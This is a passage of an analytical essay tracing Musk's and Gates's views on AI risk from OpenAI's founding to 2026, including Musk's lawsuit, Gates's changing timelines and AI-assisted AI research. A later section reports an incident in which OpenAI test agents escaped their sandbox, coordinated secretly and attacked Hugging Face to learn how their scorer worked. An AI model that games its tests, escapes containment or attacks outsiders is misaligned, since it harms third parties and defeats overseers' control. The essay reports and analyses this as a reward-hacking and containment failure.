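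The exchange is also direct evidence that the founders were discussing a runaway mechanism three weeks after the launch. They referred to a fast takeoff by name and treated it as a reason to change their policy. The exchange does not show that either man expected one. Sutskever was describing someone else's scenario in the article's terms, and he gave no probability.

The plan has two weaknesses as an answer to Alexander. First, it works only if the founders can tell when they are getting close, and in a fast takeoff they might not be able to. Gates had argued at Boao that nobody would notice the machine passing human level. Second, by the time OpenAI stopped publishing its research, Dr. Amoral might already have most of what he needed from its earlier papers.

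Sutskever's version also fails to serve the original purpose of preventing a monopoly. Altman had told Levy that many AIs would restrain one another, which requires people to have the AIs themselves. Under Sutskever's version, they would get the benefits, such as medicines or cheap software, while OpenAI kept the AI. That might be generous, but it would make OpenAI the monopolist and rely on its good intentions.

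In March 2016, a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, and Brockman tried to keep both ideas in his answer. He proposed to say that sharing everything seemed best for now, but that it might be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately. In the same email he repeated that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad one in check. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

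### What Musk was afraid of

In his private emails, Musk was preoccupied with one competitor, DeepMind. On 19 February 2016 he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if it won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not explain whether the "one mind" was a single superintelligence or the person in charge of it.

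Musk was clearer in April, when a *New York Times* journalist asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears "hysterical". He wrote to his aide that the power of AI should be spread widely and not be in the hands of "any one company or person". "That is why we created OpenAI," he added. This is the best short statement of his motive. He wrote it within five months of the launch, long before he had a lawsuit to win, though he presumably expected the newspaper to see it.

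Musk gave a more dramatic account in the spring of 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California. He had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own profit. He testified that Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines, and that Page accepted human extinction as long as AI survived.

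If that is accurate, the worry about monopoly would be less that Google might use an obedient machine to rule the world than that Google's chief might not mind if the machine stopped obeying. Such an owner would have no reason to pay for containment. This would connect Musk's fear of a Google monopoly with his fear of a machine beyond human control. It also fits his August 2014 tweet about humanity as a boot loader, a role people might choose to play for their successors.

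But this is Musk's account of a private conversation, given under oath in his own lawsuit, and it helped his case to show that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* gives some support to part of it. The book describes an argument between the two men at a party, in which Page used much the same insult. Tegmark ran the institute that had received Musk's $10 million, so he is a friendly witness, but he was writing nine years before the trial. It is harder to know whether Page seriously accepted extinction or was just defending a position in an argument over drinks. The founding emails repeatedly mention Google and DeepMind, but not Page's views about extinction.

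Musk's conduct at OpenAI is also awkward for him. By OpenAI's account, he asked in late 2017 for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and when the others refused he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla. He left in February 2018. OpenAI was his opponent in court when it published this account, but Sutskever had objected to Musk's demands at the time, in an email that became a trial exhibit. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," he wrote. "So do we." He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

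That suggests that in 2015 Musk feared a monopoly in the wrong hands, and that "any one company or person" was a broader principle than the one he acted on. His fear may still have been sincere, since people who worry about who will hold great power often conclude that they should hold it themselves.

### The verdict

The court did not settle any of this, because it found that Musk had sued too late. A nine-person advisory jury reached that finding on 18 May 2026 after about two hours of deliberation, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The jurors decided that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates.

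According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), the jurors' form instructed them to stop if they found that Musk had sued too late. They did, so they never reached the questions of whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose or whether anyone had enriched himself unjustly. Nobody knows how they would have answered, so the verdict shows neither that Musk's story was false nor that he would have won if he had sued in time.

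Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's headline, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), was premature because he had only announced the appeal. A party can normally appeal only when the trial court has finished with the whole case, and Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. When Mondaq's account appeared, some time after 10 August, she had not entered that judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

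(The Ninth Circuit does have an appeal from xAI, Musk's own AI company, but that concerns a different suit against OpenAI, over trade secrets.)

His prospects on appeal do not look good. Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* quotes Shubha Ghosh, a law professor there, who thought such findings could be appealed only in very rare circumstances because the rule on time limits is usually clear. In July the judge also appointed a mediator to try to settle the parties' remaining disputes. If the mediator succeeds, a court may never decide what OpenAI's founders promised.

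## What both men said later, and how their claims fared, 2016 to 2026

In March 2016, three months after Musk and Altman launched OpenAI, a Reddit user asked Gates whether he agreed with Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulation. Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* reports that Gates had seen no concrete proposal for regulation, but shared their view that "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence, it creates dangers", first of power and eventually of control. Musk and Altman had given the same reason for launching OpenAI.

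This is the owner's monopoly, which Gates had not mentioned in 2015. It is an odd view to credit to Hawking, whose famous warning was about machines that redesign themselves. Hutt's headline has Gates agreeing with both men "about artificial intelligence", which is much broader than what Gates wrote. He evidently had no single theory of how things would go wrong. Less than two months earlier, at the World Economic Forum, he had been concerned about an AI that did not share human goals, according to Emerj, though he did not think it pressing.

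### "There's no threat"

For the next seven years Gates mostly played the danger down. In September 2017 he told *WSJ. Magazine* that the control problem that worried Musk was not imminent and that nobody should panic about it. He said that he and Musk disagreed on this, but they disagreed about the timing, since Gates did not deny that the problem was real. In January 2018 he described AI as "simply better software". In 2019, when Microsoft was about to put $1 billion into OpenAI, he told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, "You're going to burn this billion dollars", according to a later account by Nadella reported by Windows Central. The remark suggests that Gates did not expect the missing learning algorithm to be found soon.

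OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, Gates was asked on a *Financial Times* podcast whether "strong A.I." worried him. He replied, "It's fine, there's no threat." The same week, Musk told Tesla's investors that AI was "quite dangerous technology". Mollman (2023) contrasted the two remarks in *Elon Musk says A.I. is ‘quite dangerous technology’*. Mollman also reports that Gates went on to talk about people who provoke chatbots into saying stupid things. Microsoft's new chatbot had just told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. This context makes Gates's answer milder but doesn't completely excuse it, because the question was about strong AI, not chatbots.

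Gates gave his considered view about three weeks later in an essay, "The Age of AI Has Begun". Willison noted at the time, in *The Age of AI has begun*, that the essay was mostly about philanthropy. But in a passage that BroBible reprints, Gates also asked whether a machine could "decide that humans are a threat" or conclude that its interests differed from ours. He answered that it possibly could, but that the problem was no more urgent than a few months before. He then repeated most of what he had said at Boao about a learning algorithm running at a computer's speed, which he thought might be a decade or a century away.

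So the mechanism had not changed in eight years, and "no threat" is best read as "no threat yet". A second essay, in July 2023, focused on nearer problems such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Fortune (2023) described Gates as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity, but he had set the question of superintelligence aside, not dismissed it.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Gates opposed the pause. He told ABC that "if you just pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else," you are probably hurting yourself. Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*, adds that Gates feared cyberattacks if the "bad guys" got ahead. This is an argument against a one-sided pause. The letter had asked every laboratory to stop, but Gates assumed that some wouldn't.

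### Musk starts another AI company

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given his $10 million. It asked whether people should develop minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace them, the same concern Musk had raised in his boot loader tweet. But thirteen days before the institute published the letter, Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada. He announced it that July.

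A pause would have helped Musk, who was starting late. That doesn't prove he signed in bad faith, since he had been asking for caution since 2014, but calling for a pause was awkward alongside his own AI project. He said at the launch that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would build it himself. Altman had made the same argument to him in May 2015. Musk also still feared a monopoly, now from two companies instead of one. In April 2023 he had told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI, which Microsoft was by then funding.

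Musk chose a new objective for xAI's machine: understanding the universe. He thought such a machine was unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe. In effect he was proposing a utility function, so he still thought, as he had with the spam filter, that the outcome depends on what the machine is trying to do.

Curiosity about the universe has one advantage over happiness as a goal, because a machine can't satisfy it by injecting everyone with dopamine. But a machine could find us interesting and still harm us, as biologists do with mice. It also wouldn't need to keep all of us. A pollster can learn what a country of 300 million people thinks by asking 1,000 of them, and a curious machine could find a use for the land and electricity that the rest were consuming. The outcome Musk described, in which we become a pet labrador "if we're lucky", seems closer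 to what curiosity would produce.

Musk became firmer on regulation. At MIT in 2014 he had said, tentatively, that he was "increasingly inclined" towards some oversight. In March 2023 he told Tesla's investors that "we need some kind of, like, regulatory authority", and added that he feared he might have "done some things to accelerate" AI. He did not say what those things were, but helping to found OpenAI must be one. Critics of its founding had predicted that a credible competitor would make everybody hurry.

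Musk also began to put numbers on the danger. At a conference in March 2024 he said that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the chance of AI ending humanity was 10 or 20 per cent. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent and expected a good outcome otherwise. That is closer to the answer given by participants at the general intelligence conferences in Müller and Bostrom's survey than to the one given by the most cited authors. Musk gave no date or mechanism for his figure. Meanwhile, he was developing AI as fast as he could, and at the launch of a new model in July 2025 he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it.

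In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators inside the AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Babel's *«Людство не готове до таких масштабних змін»*, a Ukrainian report, lists Musk and Altman among his supporters. Musk's full statement of support was "Dario is right", which doesn't specify which of the three measures he meant or commit his company to any of them.

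A few weeks earlier, Gates had told GeekWire that the heads of AI companies were all worried, "or all of them that I know, which is basically everybody but Elon". This might mean that Musk was the only one who was not worried, or that he was the only one Gates didn't know well enough to ask. The second reading fits both the grammar and Musk's post better.

Musk's later statements give no sign that he changed his mind about how superintelligence could become dangerous. He still feared a bad objective and a monopoly, but his response changed. In 2015 he paid other people to work on safety and helped found a non-profit. By 2023 he had turned to owning one of the competing AI companies.

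### Gates moves the date

Gates changed his position more in 2026 than Musk ever needed to, because he had started out less worried. In February 2024 he was still calm. Royle (2024), in *If Bill Gates could ask a time traveler anything*, reports that he would ask a visitor from the year 2100 how people had dealt with AI, but that he had dismissed fears of mass unemployment. By early 2025, according to Technews.lt's *Billas Gatesas įspėja jaunimą apie keturias pagrindines pasaulines grėsmes, įskaitant dirbtinį intelektą*, he listed the problem of keeping control of advanced AI as one of four threats to young people, alongside nuclear war, climate change, and bioterrorism or another pandemic.

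In another list, Gates named three risks of AI: economic disruption, "the control problem", and what bad actors could do with it. BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* quotes him as calling "containment" the biggest challenge of our time. By this he meant keeping the technology away from dangerous people, not confining a dangerous machine. He also emphasized misuse in his annual letter of January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he warned a group might use open-source AI to design a biological weapon, which he thought a greater risk than a natural pandemic.

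On 26 August Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. Most of it was about jobs, crime and children, and it treated AI that acts against its designers' intentions as a longer-term risk, according to Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Warns 'AI Transition Will Be One Of History's Most Turbulent*. He was blunter in interviews, telling Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that unless something changed there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". He told GeekWire that he used to think losing control of AI was "many years from now" but was no longer convinced of that.

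| When | What Gates said about losing control of AI |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | A concern "a few decades" after machines take over many jobs |
| September 2017 | Not imminent |
| March 2023 | Possible, but no more urgent than a few months earlier |
| August 2026 | No longer sure that it is many years off |
| 2026, at the Royal Society in London | Critical within three or four years |
| October 2026 | "Years away" |

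RBC-Ukraine's *Три роки до точки неповернення* took the Royal Society remark from *The Observer* and gives it in Ukrainian, so the exact English wording is uncertain. Watson (2026), in *Bill Gates Fearmongers “Grim” AI Cyberattack Surprises*, quotes fragments of Gates's October statement to CNN. That statement can be consistent with the Royal Society remark, since three or four years is still "years away", though it sounds like a retreat. Either way, Gates had moved his estimate of when the danger would arrive from the middle of the century to about 2030.

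Gates's view of a slowdown is less clear, because the reports conflict. In the August essay he wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but did not expect one. In September, NDTV's *"Innovation Champion" Bill Gates' Stunning U-Turn On AI* quoted him as saying that "if we could slow things down, I think we should consider that". The article broadened this to support for "any move to go slow". After he appeared on NBC later that month, Financial Express' *Bill Gates warns of 'billion deaths'* reported that he would not support slowing development. That report is a paraphrase, so his own words in the first two sources deserve more weight. His two statements and the paraphrase all fit what he said in 2023 if he would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone and oppose one that did not.

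Gates also added to his account of how superintelligence could become dangerous. At the Royal Society he described an intelligence without the biological limits of the human brain, according to Standart's *Бил Гейтс с мрачно предупреждение за света и една идея за спасение*. He had made the same argument at Boao, where he compared the brain to an "extremely slow computer". But he now listed recursive self-improvement, which he had not named in 2015, among the things that would become critical within a few years. He also explained where bad objectives come from, based on an incident that July.

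### Five years, or ten at most

In a November 2014 comment that was later deleted, Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. Whether he was right depends almost entirely on what counts as "seriously dangerous".

| What "something seriously dangerous" means | By November 2019 | By November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm in which software played some part | Yes, but this was already true in 2010 | Yes |
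| A large crime that depended on new AI | Doubtful | Yes |
| AI agents that break out of a test and attack outsiders | No | No: OpenAI's did so in July 2026 |
| A superintelligence beyond human control | No | No, and not by the end of 2026 |

On the weakest meaning, the forecast is true but useless, because the flash crash of 2010 would already have satisfied it. The large crime is a better candidate. Early in 2024 an employee of Arup, an engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated copies of his colleagues. This was serious and would not have been possible in 2014, but the software worked as the thieves intended. Musk had excluded narrow AI and was writing about superintelligences that might escape, so he was wrong on the meaning that fits the rest of his comment.

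He might reply that he had only said the *risk* was in that timeframe, and a risk can exist without anything happening. If so, nothing could have shown the forecast to be false.

If an AI system breaking out onto the internet and attacking somebody is dangerous enough to count, it happened 140 months after Musk wrote, and he had allowed 120. Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng had thought in terms of centuries. Neither was talking about an incident this small, so it does not refute them. Still, Musk's forecast was a better guide than theirs to when AI systems would start doing alarming things without permission.

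### How far self-improvement has gone

On StarTalk, Musk had worried about a machine that goes into rapid recursive self-improvement. By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work of building new ones. In the best-known measurement, Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure.

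A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 in six months looks like an explosion, but a share can't go on growing like that. Another rise of the same proportion would take it past 600 per cent. The share also overstates the effect on speed, as Amdahl's law shows. Suppose that Claude does its 26 per cent instantly and people do the other 74 at their old pace. The whole job then takes 74 per cent as long, which makes it 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Even with infinitely fast machines, the pace can't double until they have taken over half the work. (This assumes that the share measures working time, and that the machines only replace work people would have done anyway. If they also do useful things that nobody would have got round to, the gain could be larger.)

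Anthropic's other finding that month, that it had seen no sustained doubling of pace, agrees with this. That finding is also self-reported, but a company that sells Claude as a researcher has no obvious motive to understate how much Claude helps.

Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. A simple model makes the meaning clearer. Suppose that people's work improves AI by one unit, and that each unit of improvement helps AI to produce *g* more. The total is then

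1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is less than 1. With *g* at 0.3, AI's help multiplies progress by about 1.4 and the extra gains die away, and with *g* at 0.9 it multiplies progress by ten. At 1 there is no limit, and the loop would keep going without any more help from people. In this model the pace doubles when *g* reaches a half, so a company that has not seen a doubling is probably below that. The model is only a sketch, and *g* could rise with each new generation of machines.

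AI systems now help to design their successors, so Good's loop exists in that sense, but it hasn't produced an intelligence explosion. Musk had limited his warning to self-improvement that does not keep slowing down, and there is not yet enough evidence to know whether the current self-improvement will keep slowing down.

Gates was more confident by December 2026, when he published *My open letter to Congress about AI*. He wrote that AI would soon be substantially better than people at most tasks and that "there is no limit to how much better it can become". He gave no argument for this in the passage, and Benthall and Dietterich had both offered reasons to expect limits. He also wrote that models were making fewer mistakes as researchers improved the models' ability to check their own work and "improve themselves". By this account, people were still doing part of the improving, as Cunningham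 and colleagues found.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Musk doubted in 2014 that the AI companies could stop bad superintelligences "from escaping into the Internet". In July 2026, AI systems well short of superintelligence did get out. OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could hack computers. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that was supposed to have no route to the outside, but they found one. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models and data. NDTV reports that the incident began on 9 July.

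METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated and reported in August. The roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the attack was aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

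Of the four mechanisms, this fits the harmful objective. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models had become "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and gone to extreme lengths to reach it. The agents did not redesign themselves, and no owner was using them to take over anything. The case also involves a little overhang, since hundreds of agents can work at once only if somebody already has the computers to run them.

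Gates blamed reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If an honest attempt at 100 problems solves 60, and an attempt that first works out how the scorer judges the answers gets credit for all 100, the training strengthens the second approach. Gates told NDTV that, to everyone's surprise, this had "kind of motivated a form of taking shortcuts and cheating". He said he had always thought of control as "fairly far out in the future" until he saw incidents like this one.

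It is a better illustration than the spam filter, because finding out how the scorer works is a reasonable way to score well, while killing everybody is an absurd way to get rid of spam. It also does not assume that the agents were cleverer than people, since they were already good enough at hacking, the skill under test.

That last fact also supports the sceptics' case. Brooks had said that machines have no intent unless somebody gives it to them, and OpenAI had told these agents to attack computers. One could reasonably call the affair a containment failure that a better sandbox might have prevented. But no instruction covered Hugging Face, and the agents attacked it because doing so served their goal, roughly as Russell had predicted in his reply to Lanier.

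The incident is some evidence against the theory that many AIs will keep one another in check, which Altman had described to Steven Levy in 2015 and Musk had thought "probably" right. More than half of the agents joined in. This is to be expected of agents with the same maker and similar training, so it is weaker evidence about how agents from rival companies would behave.

Bill Nye had asked why people couldn't just unplug the machine. In this case OpenAI could, but only once it knew its agents were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. On NBC in September, Gates denied that AI was already out of control, arguing that computers can still be switched off and that AI does not yet control millions of robots. He also thought a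 kill switch was not enough without monitoring and records of what the systems are doing, and the July attack supports him on both points.

In December, according to Open Magazine's *Bill Gates warns AI race is crossing dangerous limits*, Gates called the early safeguards "foolish in a sense" because their designers had assumed that a single company would hold the dangerous system and could decline to release it. The criticism applies to OpenAI's founders. Sutskever's plan of January 2016, to which Musk replied "Yup", was more or less to withhold such a system, which does nothing about other companies.

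### Did anyone notice the human level?

At Boao, Gates had predicted that a machine with the right learning algorithm would jump past the human level before anyone could be sure it had reached it.

The systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors got most of their knowledge from text that people had already written, much of it on the internet. In that sense, Gates was right that people had been "building the content base for the superintelligence". The approach worked well on his own favourite test. In 2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a system that could pass a school-leavers' biology exam, and expected this to take two or three years. He wrote in his March 2023 essay that it took only a few months, and that the model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right.

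But GPT-3 learned differently from people. OpenAI released it in 2020 after training it on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), or very roughly 225 billion words. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million by the age of twenty. GPT-3 therefore had some 1,500 times as much language as a twenty-year-old and was worse at most things. Ng had noticed the same about translation programs in 2015. Gates's argument depended on running an algorithm as good as the brain's on a much faster computer, but researchers found a worse algorithm that they could train on far more data than a person could take in.

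Because of that difference, most of the jump did not happen. An algorithm that has to learn from the whole internet improves as its makers add text and computers, so they produced a series of models, each somewhat better than the last. The Center on Long-Term Risk had more or less predicted this with its example of a machine that reads like a six-year-old.

Machines also overtook people at different times in different subjects, so there was no single moment when they reached human level. They passed the biology examination in 2022. Gates realised only at the end of 2025 that his own programming skill, on which he had founded Microsoft, was out of date. At the Royal Society he expected machines to surpass people in mathematical research, engineering and biological modelling in the next few years. Physical work would come later still.

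His claim that one would hardly know when a machine was just at the human level has therefore come half true, for the wrong reason. No one can name the date, and people still argue about whether it has passed. But this is because the machines are far above people at some things and below them at others, not because everything happened between two Monday tests. Anyone who wanted a warning has had several years of it. The worry that the danger would arrive before people could start work on it was the most alarming part of his argument, and it is the part that the record supports least. (The learning algorithm he described, which would do with a lifetime's experience what present systems do with the internet, may still be waiting for somebody to find it.)

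### Jobs first, danger later

In January 2015 Gates expected trouble over jobs to come a few decades before any danger from machine intelligence. He did not expect a dramatic labour problem within ten years, and by January 2025 there had not been one. In his August 2026 essay he cited only early signs, such as data suggesting that in occupations exposed to AI, employment had fallen more among young workers than among older ones.

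In 2015 Gates expected a few decades to pass between machines doing many of our jobs and machines becoming intelligent enough to be a concern. That gap has not held up. The attack on Hugging Face came while economists were still arguing about whether AI had eliminated any jobs. Gates told GeekWire that people in AI used to name thresholds at which the industry would stop and think hard: easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, emotional dependence on machines, large job losses, and loss of control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. He may be exaggerating about some of them, and on NBC a month later he named people with bad intentions as the greatest danger for now. But he no longer describes problems that people can deal with one at a time.

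Gates also got the order of advances wrong. On Reddit he had expected robots to pick fruit and move hospital patients within about ten years, long before machine intelligence became a concern. Instead, programs that can write software and break into other companies' computers arrived before robots that can pick strawberries. In August 2026 he told Axios that "other than robots, I'd say the bad stuff is imminent".
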